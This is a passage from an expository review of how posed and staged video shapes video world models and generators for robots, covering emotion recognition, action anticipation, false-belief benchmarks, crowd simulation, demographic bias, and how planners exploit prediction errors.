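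The recording conditions explain some of that gap. People who posed usually faced the camera and kept their heads still, while the spontaneous clips showed smaller faces and more head movement, which make emotions harder for the software to recognise. But the posed faces were also closer to the textbook pattern for each emotion, such as a wrinkled nose for disgust, and the software did better on clips that matched the pattern.

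Posed smiles also widened faster than spontaneous ones in two experiments that Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues (2025) report in *The portrait of Dorian Gray*. The researchers tracked reflective markers on the corners of people's mouths in three dimensions. In the first experiment, 17 people smiled at comedy scenes and later posed a smile on request. The posed smiles widened at a peak speed of 34 millimetres per second, compared with 19 for the spontaneous ones. In the second, 25 people watched videos of others laughing, and the peak speeds were 48 for posed smiles and 19 for spontaneous ones. The posed smiles always came second, after the participants had been laughing, and Straulino and colleagues suspect that this made the second group's posed smiles faster.

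A model that has learned to recognise smiles as wide and quick could classify a real one as indifference. It might also rely on the wrong part of the face. According to *The Role of Movement Kinematics in Facial Emotion Expression Production and Recognition*, eyebrow and mouth speed both distinguished happiness, anger and sadness when people posed them, but only eyebrow speed did when the emotions were spontaneous.

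How far this applies to films is less clear, because most of the posed faces came from people making an expression on request rather than actors playing a scene. One of the posed collections that Krumhuber and colleagues tested, GEMEP, shows actors performing emotional scenarios. Viewers rated it among the most intense and most natural of the 14 collections. *Expression Authenticity* also treats the division between posed and spontaneous expressions as too crude, and attributes differences in intensity more to how researchers obtain an expression than to whether the person feels the emotion. A good film performance may therefore mislead a model less than a stock clip of someone smiling on request.

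### From television hugs to kitchen work

Television was an early source of training data for machines that predict what people will do next. Vondrick, Pirsiavash and Torralba (2015), in *Anticipating Visual Representations from Unlabeled Video*, downloaded more than 600 hours of popular television shows from YouTube and trained a neural network to predict what would be on screen one second later. Predicting every pixel was too hard, so the network *g* predicted a summary of the future frame. An existing image-recognition network, φ, supplied the correct summary, and training minimised

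‖*g*(current frame) − φ(frame one second later)‖².

This method works less well when the future is uncertain. If half of all embraces lead to a hug and half to a kiss, the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average of the two, which may resemble neither. Vondrick and colleagues therefore had the network make three predictions. During training, they assigned each example to whichever prediction came closest and improved only that one, so the three could specialise in different futures.

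The test used 300 clips from television shows in which people were about to shake hands, high-five, hug or kiss. Given a single frame from one second before the action, the system predicted the right action 43.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 36.2% for the best simpler method. Twelve human volunteers averaged 71.7%, and their majority vote was right 85.8% of the time. One of the system's mistakes came from a comic scene in which one man was about to offer a handshake and the other a high-five. Comedy writers favour unusual social behaviour, and they presumably chose this moment because the two men misread each other.

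In a rare comparison of training footage, Vondrick and colleagues also retrained the network on 400 hours of web video, mostly sports and tutorials. Accuracy was 43.6%, practically the same as with television. The type of footage mattered only when they left out a final step that adapts the classifier to the network's errors. Accuracy was then 35.4% with television and 29.1% with web video. Labelled examples from the setting where a system will work can apparently make up for unsuitable pretraining.

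That doesn't settle whether networks learn the wrong lessons about private life from television, because both the test clips and the labelled examples came from television. A full comparison would also test both networks on unscripted greetings at home. If television exaggerates the signs that a hug is coming, the network trained on it should lose more accuracy on those greetings than the one trained on sports and tutorials.

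Later researchers kept using television for a while. *TTPP* (2020) tested its system on the same 300 clips and on 27 episodes of series such as *Breaking Bad* and *Modern Family*. *Human Action Anticipation*, a 2024 survey by Lai, Toyer and colleagues, covers eleven datasets in a field that now includes driving and assistance as well as robots. One of the main tests today is EPIC-KITCHENS-100, which has 100 hours of cooking in 45 kitchens, filmed from the cook's point of view. A system watches until one second before an action begins and makes five guesses about it, such as "open fridge". Its score is the percentage of cases in which one of the five is right, averaged over the kinds of action.

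Assran and colleagues used V-JEPA 2 for this test much as Vondrick and colleagues had used their network, having it predict a summary of the frame one second ahead. It scored 39.7, against 27.6 for an earlier system, PlausiVL. The winner of the 2026 competition, which Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *JFAA*, adds a small trained classifier to V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2. In October, *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) reported a score of 45.5 for a new model, VANE, which improved most at predicting which object the cook would use next.

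Recipes make a cook's next step fairly predictable, and the cook isn't usually reacting to anybody. A robot offering a cup must also judge when to act, which seems harder. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 1,000 questions about people in videos, covering what those people needed and how to respond. The models scored lowest on questions about timing.

### Reactions that the prompt leaves out

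World models have to show what people do next, not just name it. In *SVBench*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by turning classic psychology experiments into prompts for video generators. In one, a woman keeps reaching for a pen under a table but can't get it, while a boy stands nearby watching. The prompt doesn't include what the boy does next. Most people would expect him to help, and the test is whether he does in the generated clip.

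The researchers collected 30 experimental paradigms from psychology. The main test used the 15 that fit into clips of five to ten seconds, with nine prompts for each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered five yes-or-no questions about every clip: whether it showed the intended phenomenon, followed the prompt, had people react sensibly, made cues such as gaze visible, and looked plausible. The table gives the percentage of points each generator earned. The figure for each dimension is the unweighted average of its task scores.

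| Generator | Pursuing goals | Shared attention | Coordination | Emotion and helping | Social norms | Helping based on what others see | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 77 | 77 | 86 | 85 | 74 | 84 | 79.6 |
| Veo 3.1 | 74 | 78 | 75 | 78 | 68 | 53 | 72.4 |
| Hailuo 02 | 53 | 55 | 43 | 68 | 61 | 42 | 56.4 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 47 | 49 | 54 | 61 | 54 | 42 | 52.2 |
| Wan2.2 | 50 | 48 | 56 | 57 | 36 | 33 | 48.3 |
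| LongCat-Video | 29 | 44 | 46 | 47 | 25 | 40 | 39.2 |
| HunyuanVideo | 24 | 39 | 27 | 31 | 31 | 24 | 30.8 |
| LTX 1.0 | 24 | 27 | 29 | 29 | 31 | 18 | 27.6 |

Clips can earn some credit in these scores without showing the intended phenomenon. In one clip, a man was supposed to follow a woman's gaze to a drawer, but the two just talked to each other. The clip still earned one point out of five for looking plausible. Ten people rated 160 of the clips and were stricter than Gemini about whether the intended phenomenon appeared and whether the reactions made sense.

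Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 both scored 100% on showing concern for someone in distress. They scored 62% and 49% on helping a person who can't complete a physical task, which is closer to a household robot's work. The training footage might explain the difference, because characters in dramas often comfort each other. But a hug is also easier to generate than a hand picking up a pen and passing it over, because these generators often get contact wrong.

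Peng and colleagues also wrote easy, medium and hard versions of the prompts by adding or removing cues such as gaze, facial expressions and pointing. Hailuo's score fell from 62.6% on the easy prompts to 49.8% on the hard ones, and Kling's from 58.0% to 44.6%. Models that had learned about people from performers who signal every motive would be likely to show this pattern, but so would any weak model given less information. Sora and Veo scored higher on the hard prompts, perhaps because the easy versions include more cues than a generator can fit into a short clip.

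None of the fifteen short tasks comes from the group on mental states. The best-known experiment in that group is the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Children who understand false beliefs predict that Sally will look in the basket. The story is too long for current clips, so Peng and colleagues placed it among the other fifteen paradigms, which they left out of the main results.

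### People who know too much

*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of length by stating the belief in words. A generator receives a picture and a description of what the person in it believes, wants or has noticed, but no instruction about what the person does. In the paper's example, a man believes an object is in a box when it is somewhere else, so he should open the empty box. If the generator has him go straight to the object, he is acting on a fact he has no way of knowing. Li and colleagues call this omniscient bias and describe it as a frequent failure.

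The benchmark pairs each of 372 pictures with two descriptions that differ in the person's state of mind, for 744 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the clips and agreed with a panel of ten people 92% of the time about whether the person in the clip did the right thing. The table gives the results for 11 generators, and its last column shows how often the scene stayed consistent with the facts after the person acted.

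| Generator | Visual quality (1–5) | Common-sense plausibility (1–5) | Intended action (%) | Consistent scene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Kling V3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 47.2 | 66.3 |
| Wan 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 39.0 | 59.9 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 4.3 | 4.3 | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 28.7 | 54.0 |
| CogVideoX | 3.9 | 4.0 | 27.7 | 54.2 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 23.0 | 68.3 |
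| LongCat-Video | 4.4 | 4.6 | 22.2 | 65.1 |
| Runway Gen-4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 18.6 | 49.4 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 13.0 | 32.5 |
| LTX 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 58.7 |

A video model's visual quality did not indicate how well it predicted people's intentions. Veo 3.1 showed the intended action most often but tied for the lowest visual quality, while LTX 2.3 showed it least often and had a visual score of 4.3.

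Omniscient bias can't be the main reason for most of these low scores. A generator that always sent the man to the object's real location would be right whenever his belief was true and wrong whenever it was false, so it would score 50% on pairs of this kind. A generator that ignored the description and always showed the same one of the two candidate actions would also score 50%. Ten of the eleven scored below 50%, so they must often have shown neither action, or the wrong one each time. Veo's results also support this conclusion. It scored 58.3% on prompts about beliefs and 61.6% on prompts about desires, where omniscient bias shouldn't matter.

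Li and colleagues also report how often each generator got both versions of a pair right. This would be a better test of whether a generator tracks beliefs, but the figures conflict with the totals. The paper reports that Kling got both versions right in 50.0% of pairs, which would mean it was right on at least 50% of the same prompts overall.

### Mistaken people in fiction

Drama often depends on false beliefs. Romeo poisons himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, and farces and thrillers regularly let the audience know something that a character doesn't. Films probably contain more of these situations than tutorials or ordinary evenings at home do, so training on films doesn't by itself explain omniscient bias, in which a model has people act on things they can't know. Films may still contribute to the bias because their characters do what the plot requires, but neither benchmark paper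 traces the errors it reports to the training footage.

Cutting the films into clips might explain more. A thriller may show a thief emptying a safe and, ten minutes later, the owner opening it. Training clips often last only seconds, so the two events would end up in separate examples, and nothing in the second would indicate what the owner expected to find. Training on clips long enough to include both events could preserve the connection, but only if the model can retain information about the theft until the owner opens the safe.

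The wording of the prompts is another possible cause, as it was for the milk carton that rose despite a prompt about a failed lift. If a generator was trained on captions of visible events, its training data may have included few examples of how a belief such as "he believes the keys are in the box" affects behaviour. One could test this by giving the generator film of the story instead of a written description. In one version, the man watches somebody move the keys, and in the other he is out of the room when they are moved. If a generator that fails with the written belief sends him to where he would believe the keys are in both filmed versions, its main problem is the wording.

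A robot would have to infer what the people around it believe from video, because nobody writes those beliefs down. For example, it might carry hot tea behind a person at a sink who hasn't heard it coming. If its world model has learned that people generally avoid obstacles in plain view, it may predict that the person will step around its arm, even though the arm is visible to the camera but not to the person. The planner would then choose a path that is safe only if the person knows the robot is there.

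## Personal space, crowds and social roles

A robot carrying tea through a busy room has to predict where people will walk, how much space they will leave and who is likely to be doing what. People follow unwritten rules about all of this. Staged footage can distort those rules, because directors tell the extras in a crowd scene where to walk and casting directors choose who plays a surgeon.

### Walking paths in generated crowds

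Crowds are a convenient test of social expectations because researchers have many recordings of real pedestrians to compare with. *PEDRA* (Appelle and Lynch, 2025) tested five open video generators this way. The researchers wrote 180 descriptions of public places, from near-empty parks to packed markets, and had each generator make five clips of about five seconds from each description. Software then tracked every person and took the bottom of their outline as the position of their feet. To convert pixels to metres, the researchers estimated the camera's position and the depth of the scene. If the average person appeared implausibly short or tall, they rescaled the scene to make the average height 1.7 metres.

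The table compares the results with ten real pedestrian datasets. Its fourth column gives the percentage of recorded positions in which a person was within 10 centimetres of someone else, which the researchers count as a collision.

| Source | Average speed (m/s) | Distance to nearest walker (m) | Collisions (%) | People in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrians | 0.91 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 13.8 |
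| LTX-Video | 0.80 | 0.74 | 7.62 | 33.8 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.66 | 0.69 | 9.88 | 35.4 |
| Wan2.1 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 5.33 | 56.8 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 5.77 | 28.5 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.38 | 1.06 | 2.68 | 22.8 |

LTX-Video came closest to real walking speed, while people in Open-Sora's clips moved at less than half that speed. Open-Sora did best on spacing and collisions, and HunyuanVideo did worst, with about eight times the real collision rate.

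The generated scenes were more crowded than the real ones, and crowding alone brings people closer together and slows them down. Crowding probably explains many of the collisions, since the collision rate averaged over the five generators was 1.71% in sparse scenes and 7.57% in crowded ones. But it doesn't explain the low speeds, because people in the sparse generated scenes averaged 0.66 m/s with about five people in view, while the real pedestrians averaged 0.91 m/s with almost three times as many.

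General slow motion doesn't explain the models' ranking by pedestrian speed well. LTX-Video produced the fastest walkers here, although it ran at roughly half speed in Gao and colleagues' audit of playback speed. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and errors in estimating the scale of an invented scene would also change the measured speeds.

Starting from a real picture changes the results considerably. In an earlier study, *Can Image-To-Video Models Simulate Pedestrian Dynamics?* (Appelle and Lynch, 2025), three generators continued frames from real recordings of four places. At one place, CogVideoX1.5 made people walk at 2.43 m/s, when the real average was 1.29 m/s. A related version of the same model had produced some of the slowest walkers from text prompts. These models therefore don't seem to have one default walking speed.

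The earlier study also measured how close people came when they passed each other. The real average ranged from 1.57 to 3.21 metres across scenes. In Wan2.1's clips, it stayed between 2.46 and 2.89 metres, so people kept too far apart in the tightest scene and came too close in the most open ones. A robot that learned personal space from such clips might keep a reasonable distance on average but misjudge it in a narrow corridor.

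Much of the crowd behaviour was plausible. People in the generated clips mostly kept to pavements, avoided the water on a pier and formed a funnel as they left a market. When one generator continued a picture of an arriving train, the doors opened and people got on. Like real pedestrians, walkers also slowed down as the crowd around them thickened.

However, people sometimes merged, walked straight through each other or vanished. Depending on the generator, 29% to 34% of the tracked paths ended well inside the frame. Some of these are tracking failures, since the software also loses real people who pass behind others. Appelle and Lynch therefore ran the same software on real recordings and on generated continuations of them, and scored the difference between the two, with 0 meaning no difference. Vanishing was a much bigger problem for Open-Sora, which scored 0.51, than for LTX-Video, which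 scored 0.13.

The selection of training video may partly explain these errors. Appelle and Lynch note that Wan's developers removed crowded street scenes to get clearer motion, and that HunyuanVideo's developers dropped videos of more than five people when fine-tuning for some tasks. Nobody has trained either model with the crowds left in, so the effect of these choices is unknown. Image compression, which can blur small figures, is another possible cause. Some prompts also produced streaks of blurred people, as in a time-lapse, probably because time-lapse shots of busy streets are common in edited video.

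Walking paths can't show whether the gap between two people was polite, because that depends on whether they are friends, strangers or next to each other in a queue. Peng and colleagues tested this more directly with a benchmark whose social-norms score comes from prompts about personal space, queueing and the postures people use to show dominance. *RULER-Bench* (2025) includes similar tasks on everyday manners, household safety and traffic rules.

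### Who plays which part

When a prompt asks for a video of a nurse without describing the nurse, the generator fills in the nurse's appearance. In *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's Sora twelve short prompts, such as "A doctor working", ten times each. All the nurses and secretaries were women, all the muscular people were men, and nearly all the chief executives were men. When the researchers added that the chief executive could be male or female, all ten clips still showed men. The clips did show the requested sex when the prompt specified one.

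Ten clips can reveal a strong tendency but not its exact size. A generator that shows men in 75% of clips would still show only men in about 6% of ten-clip tests.

Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, compared Sora's output with employment statistics. They generated 30 videos for each of 17 occupations and 7 academic awards, mostly showing a face on a grey background. CLIP, a neural network trained on images and their captions, converted each video into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers then measured whether a video *E* was more similar to videos of one group, *A*, or another, *B*:

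*s*(*E*) = average similarity of *E* to *A* − average similarity of *E* to *B*.

The effect size, *d*, is the difference in *s* divided by the standard deviation of *s*, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. In one test, *A* and *B* were videos made from pleasant words, such as "love", and unpleasant ones, such as "filth". Videos of European Americans were closer to the pleasant set than videos of African Americans were (*d* = 1.13), and videos of women were closer to it than videos of men were (*d* = 1.07). For comparison, the effect for flowers over insects was 1.54.

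Across the occupations, the gender effect correlated at 0.93 with the percentage of men in the job, and the race effect at 0.83 with the percentage of white workers. For the awards, the correlations with male and non-Black winners were 0.88 and 0.99. Sun and colleagues conclude that Sora's bias largely reflects real inequalities.

A generator can exaggerate real differences between jobs and still correlate highly with them. If the real percentages of men in three jobs were 20, 50 and 80, and a generator showed 0, 50 and 100, the correlation would be 1. For each of three occupations, apparently including doctors, human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos, although around two in five American doctors are women. The effect sizes for these jobs were still below 0.5, apparently because CLIP also responded to work clothes. A correlation of 0.99 across only seven awards may also depend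 on one or two of them.

Sun and colleagues then added instructions to avoid bias, which moved the results towards women and Black people regardless of where they had started. That helped with jobs that Sora had associated with white people or men, but it strengthened the existing association between women and nursing. Videos of jobs with many Black workers had leaned slightly towards European Americans (an average *d* of 0.27). With the instructions, several of these jobs, including janitor and postal worker, leaned towards African Americans instead.

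### Bias from words and ratings

Outsiders can't inspect Sora's components, so Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRT2V*, looked for the source of gender bias in an open generator, Open-Sora. They examined its text encoder, the component that converts a prompt into an embedding before the video model uses it. Open-Sora uses CLIP for part of this work. For each job, the researchers compared the embedding of a neutral prompt with those of prompts that specified a man or a woman:

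bias = similarity(neutral, male) − similarity(neutral, female).

The direction of this bias broadly matched the sex that Open-Sora showed more often. The researchers then shifted the embeddings to counteract it, without retraining the video model. People labelled 60 videos per job, and the resulting scores for distance from an even split imply that the more common sex's share fell from 100% to about 78% for chief executives, from 96% to 68% for doctors and from 99% to 71% for nurses. Teachers were already fairly balanced, at about 63%, and changed little.

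Zhong and colleagues conclude that the text encoder is the main source of the bias, but their experiment shows only that changing the embedding can reduce it. Open-Sora reliably generates women when prompts specify them, so moving the embedding towards "female doctor" should produce more women whether the bias began in the encoder or in the footage. Researchers could test which source matters more by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining the video model on footage with equal numbers of male and female doctors.

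However, the experiment suggests that a video model can pick up some of CLIP's associations through the encoder, which was trained on captioned images rather than film, even if the model's own training footage is balanced.

Many developers also tune a finished generator with a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two pictures people will prefer. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned one generator with three such reward models. Their prompts described a person doing one of 42 everyday activities, such as baking or driving. Three vision-language models then labelled the people in the results. The prompts for the gender test named an ethnicity but not a gender, and those for the ethnicity test named neither.

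| Version of the generator | Men (%) | White people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90 | 89 |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 96 | 87 |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61 | 93 |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69 | 88 |

The percentages are converted from the paper's scores. For ethnicity, the conversion assumes that each score is relative to an even split among the groups that appeared, because the percentages add up to 100 only on that assumption. If so, Cai and colleagues are wrong to credit HPSv2.1 with a better balance for white people. The score for white over-representation fell because fewer groups appeared, while the percentage of white people rose.

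Tuning greatly raised or lowered the percentage of men, depending on the reward model. HPSv2.0 gave higher scores to pictures of men, and the other two slightly favoured women. To check the cause, Cai and colleagues trained two reward models on the same pairs of pictures, one to prefer the man in each pair and the other to prefer the woman. Men made up 98% of the people shown after tuning with the first model and 65% with the second. The generator was pretrained on the same video in both cases, so footage alone can't explain which people a finished model shows.

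These experiments used older generators, and the preference data show only a weak pattern. Raters favoured men for 18 of 26 activities in one collection and women for 11 of 18 in another, and chance could explain either result.

### Violence and local manners

Films underrepresent women and girls. *Inequality in 1,700 Popular Films* (Smith, Pieper and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 32% of speaking characters in the 100 top-grossing films of 2023 were women or girls, barely more than in 2007. A model that reproduced those proportions would make about two-thirds of its people male. The generator in Cai and colleagues' study made 90% of its people male before any tuning, so even training on nothing but those films would not fully explain its bias unless training exaggerated the imbalance.

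Violence in film is harder to compare with violence in life. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put the world's homicide rate at 5.8 per 100,000 people in 2021. At that rate, if every film followed 50 people for a year, about one film in 350 would include a killing. In *Trends of Violence in Movies During the Past Half Century*, Fotouhi, Tohidi and colleagues searched the subtitles of more than 160,000 English-language films from 1970 to 2020 for forms of "kill" and "murder", and found that use of these words had increased. Subtitles are an imperfect guide, because detectives discuss murders that the audience never sees, and a fight may have no dialogue.

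None of the benchmarks described here measures how often a generator adds violence to a neutral scene. A test could start with a photograph of someone chopping vegetables next to another person and count the generated continuations that include a threat. The count may be close to zero, since developers often filter out violent footage. But if it isn't, a household robot could treat an ordinary cook as dangerous and refuse to pass them a knife.

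There is more evidence on manners that vary between countries. For *CultureVidBench*, Han, Su and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 prompts about life in 12 countries, and three people from each country rated a sample of the resulting videos. Veo 3.1 Fast, the best of the seven generators, scored 0.766 out of 1 for showing the right cultural details. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5, the only one designed mainly to simulate the world, scored 0.403, and only LTX-2.3 scored lower.

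Cosmos also scored only 0.466 for showing the requested action and 0.409 for realism, so much of its problem is probably general weakness rather than a particular difficulty with other cultures. Comparing countries is more informative. Across the seven generators, an automatic judge gave similar scores in every country for following the prompt and for picture quality, but its scores for cultural details varied much more and were higher for the United States than for Ethiopia or Malaysia. Buildings, clothes and food were also generally easier than greetings and ceremonies. In one case, HunyuanVideo turned the Japanese board game shogi into something like chess.

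In *CultureScore*, Rani, Dai and colleagues (2026) assessed how people look and what they do separately. They made 6,174 videos of scenes from ten countries with three video generators, and a vision-language model answered questions about each video, such as whether a greeting had the right gestures in the right order. Wan 2.2 scored highest overall, at 56.8%, and Veo 3.1 Fast scored highest on behaviour, at 52.1%. All three generators did better on settings, scoring from 59.0% to 69.3%. People from the countries concerned ranked LTX-2 last, although an automatic measure of visual quality had ranked it first.

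Both studies named the country or culture in most of their prompts. A home robot may get no such hint, so its model has to infer the local manners from the scene or default to whatever is most common in its training video. In Korea, for example, it is polite to receive something from an older person with both hands. A model trained on mostly one-handed exchanges might interpret the second hand as an attempt to steady a slipping object. *VideoNorms* (2025) tests whether models recognise social norms in American and Chinese clips, but a model that can name a norm won't necessarily predict the movements that follow from it.

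### From stereotypes to a robot's actions

The best-known evidence that learned stereotypes can change a robot's behaviour predates today's video world models. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a CLIP-based robot controller in simulation. They gave it blocks with photographs of faces and told it, for example, to put the criminal in a box. A photograph of a face can't show that someone is a criminal, so a well-designed robot would have refused. This one picked up blocks anyway, and it chose Black men's faces more often than white men's.

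The controller matched words to still pictures and didn't predict what anyone would do, so the experiment can't show whether stereotypes also reach robots through video. A later paper, *Encoding Inequity* (2025), studies demographic bias in caregiving robots driven by language models. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) varies object colour and camera position across 2,127 robot tasks and reports that robots performed better with vivid colours than with dull ones. Han and colleagues also mention RoboTrustBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests video world models for robots with unusual or adversarial instructions.

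Nobody appears to have published an equivalent of Hundt and colleagues' experiment for a video world model. The studies of Sora and Open-Sora don't fill this gap, because they ask what a nurse will look like. A robot's camera already shows the person, and its model has to predict what that person will do. Stereotypes could still affect that prediction through Bayes' rule:

p(role | appearance) ∝ p(appearance | role) × p(role).

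Suppose a hospital ward has equal numbers of doctors and nurses. In the training video, 5% of doctors and 95% of nurses are women, while on the ward the figures are 40% and 88%. When a woman in scrubs walks in, a model that relies on the video gives her a 5% chance of being a doctor. The correct figure is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.88), or 31%. A robot carrying surgical instruments might then go to the wrong person. A name badge or a few seconds of her behaviour could correct the error, if the model uses them.

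Errors in walking speed could affect a robot more directly. Suppose a person is 3 metres from a doorway and the robot needs 4 seconds to get through it. At the real average of 0.91 m/s, the person arrives after 3.3 seconds and meets the robot in the doorway. A planner that assumed the 0.56 m/s typical of Wan2.1's clips would predict arrival after 5.4 seconds and send the robot through. A robot that kept tracking the person could stop in time, but one that relied on a long rollout might not. The planner would make the same mistake if the predicted person vanished halfway to the door.

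Researchers could test for stereotypes by editing a photograph of someone facing a robot to change the person's apparent sex, age or skin colour, while keeping the pose and room the same. They would give the world model each version with the same robot movement and random seeds, then compare how often it predicted that the person would take the cup, step back or ignore the robot. They would also need to check whether the planner chose a different movement, since a small change in the prediction may not affect the decision.

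Some differences would be legitimate. Older people tend to walk more slowly, for example, so the researchers would need recordings of real people for comparison. They would also need a control in which only the person's shirt changed colour. *RoboView-Bias* suggests that colour alone can affect a robot's performance, so without that control, a reaction to brightness could be mistaken for a reaction to skin colour.

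## What the errors and the pretraining do to real robots

Planning makes a wrong prediction more likely to affect what a robot does. The planner can select a movement because it is good or because the model scores it too highly.

### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a robot has to get a full cup to the far side of a table. It can carry the cup slowly, carry it quickly or push it. The model predicts both ways of carrying well, but in its rollouts a pushed cup slides smoothly and hardly ever tips over. With invented numbers, the chances of success are:

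| Action | Real chance | Predicted chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry slowly | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| Carry quickly | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| Push | 0.50 | 0.95 | +0.45 |

The planner chooses to push, and its regret is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The model overestimates the chance of success by an average of 0.14 across the three actions, but by 0.45 for pushing, the action the robot carries out. Underestimating pushing by 0.45 would have done no harm, because the model would have given it a 5% chance and the robot would have carried the cup slowly. Overestimating all three actions equally would also have been harmless, since carrying slowly would still have ranked first.

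Even errors that average out to zero make a planner overrate the action it picks when it compares many options. Suppose all the actions are equally good, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest of three estimates will be too high by about 0.08, and the highest of 100 by about 0.25. In statistics, this is called the optimiser's curse (*Search or Scoring?*, 2026).

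A longer search can therefore produce a worse plan. *CriticJEPA* (2026) expresses the problem as

predicted cost = true cost − optimism.

When a planner's search lowers the predicted distance from the goal, the true distance may be falling, or the optimism (the amount by which the prediction understates the true distance) may be rising. When the paper's planner searched for up to 90 steps from each of 720 starting points, the predicted distance kept falling but optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7, so the extra search mostly improved the prediction rather than the result.

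Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how this affects success rates in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. They ran a standard sampling planner for 30 rounds of 300 action sequences each and executed its current plan in a simulator after every round. On a task called Wall, in which an agent must go through a door into another room, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Within 30 rounds, the planner had found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those.

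The model's predictions did not show which plans were bad. On Wall, the predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 37% when it was restricted to actions within the range of the training data. The same restriction made no difference on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

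Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to training data in which some recorded positions did not match the frames. The search settled on plans that exploited the mismatch. After fine-tuning on corrected labels, the success rate was 82%. Researchers have rarely followed a data error all the way to a failed action, but this one was in the labels of a simulated task and did not involve films or acting.

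Some planners are much less prone to the problem. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, but the other six lost at most 8%. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners and found that they all overestimated reward by similar amounts, from 2.05 to 2.19 units over the shortest planning distance. It found no evidence that its gradient-based method, when combined with sampling, exploited the model more than sampling alone did. These similar errors suggest that the model overrates most plans, which does less damage than overrating a few bad ones.

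Engineers can also limit the search. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) samples movements close to the one a trained policy would make, so it exploits errors less, though it still exploits some. Another option is to have the robot observe the real scene more often. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2.1, which could rank actions reliably only five to ten steps ahead, on 16 tasks that took 16 to 53 steps. The robot rarely finished a task when it planned entirely from its own predictions after the first observation. Observing the outcome of each step helped a little, and giving the planner nearby intermediate goals helped most.

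### Support and the limit on regret

How much regret can a model's errors cause? Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, derive an upper limit that depends on the training data as well as the model. Their data consist of clips, each with a scene *x*, an action *a* and a video of the result. The limit uses these quantities:

- *û*(*x*, *a*) is the value that the model predicts for an action, such as its chance of success;
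- ε is the typical error in those predictions on the training data, after subtracting any error that all the actions in a scene share;
- α_π(*x*, *a*) = π(*a* | *x*) ÷ π_b(*a* | *x*) is the probability that planner π takes an action, divided by the action's share of the recordings from similar scenes.

If *a*\* is the best action, π\* is a planner that always takes it, and *û*_π is the predicted value of what the actual planner does, then

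regret ≤ ε × ‖α_π\* − α_π‖ + average of [*û*(*x*, *a*\*) − *û*_π(*x*)].

The double bars mean the root-mean-square size over the recordings. Regret is at most the model's error times the mismatch in support, plus the predicted loss from not taking the best action. That predicted loss is zero or negative for a planner that always picks the highest prediction, but it can be positive for a more cautious one that stays close to what the recordings show.

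In the cup example, the best action and the chosen action are both single choices, so the mismatch is √(1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their shares of the recordings. If the recordings contain all three actions equally often, the mismatch is √6 ≈ 2.45 and ε is about 0.22. The predicted loss is 0.88 − 0.95 = −0.07. The limit is then

0.22 × 2.45 − 0.07 ≈ 0.47,

slightly above the actual regret of 0.40.

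Now suppose that only 2% of the recordings show pushing and the rest are split evenly between the two ways of carrying. The mismatch rises to 7.21 and the limit to about 1.08. Regret can't exceed 1 when the outcome is a chance of success, so the limit no longer rules anything out. But ε falls to 0.16, even though the model makes the same predictions, because its large error is now on an action that rarely appears. A developer who looked only at average error would think the second model was better.

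Nobody knows the best action in advance, so Kim and colleagues turn the limit into a test that doesn't need it. They call the test a certificate, and it compares the planner with a rule that always takes one fixed action, *b*:

Cert_b = average of [*û*_π(*x*) − *û*(*x*, *b*)] − ε × ‖α_b − α_π‖.

This is the planner's predicted advantage over the fixed action, minus the amount by which model error and thin support could have exaggerated it. The researchers trust the model for planning if, for every fixed action, the result is above zero or within a small tolerance below it. The planner that pushes the cup would fail this test, because its predicted advantage over carrying slowly is 0.07 and the amount to subtract is 0.54 even when the recordings are evenly divided.

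### Convincing video and good decisions

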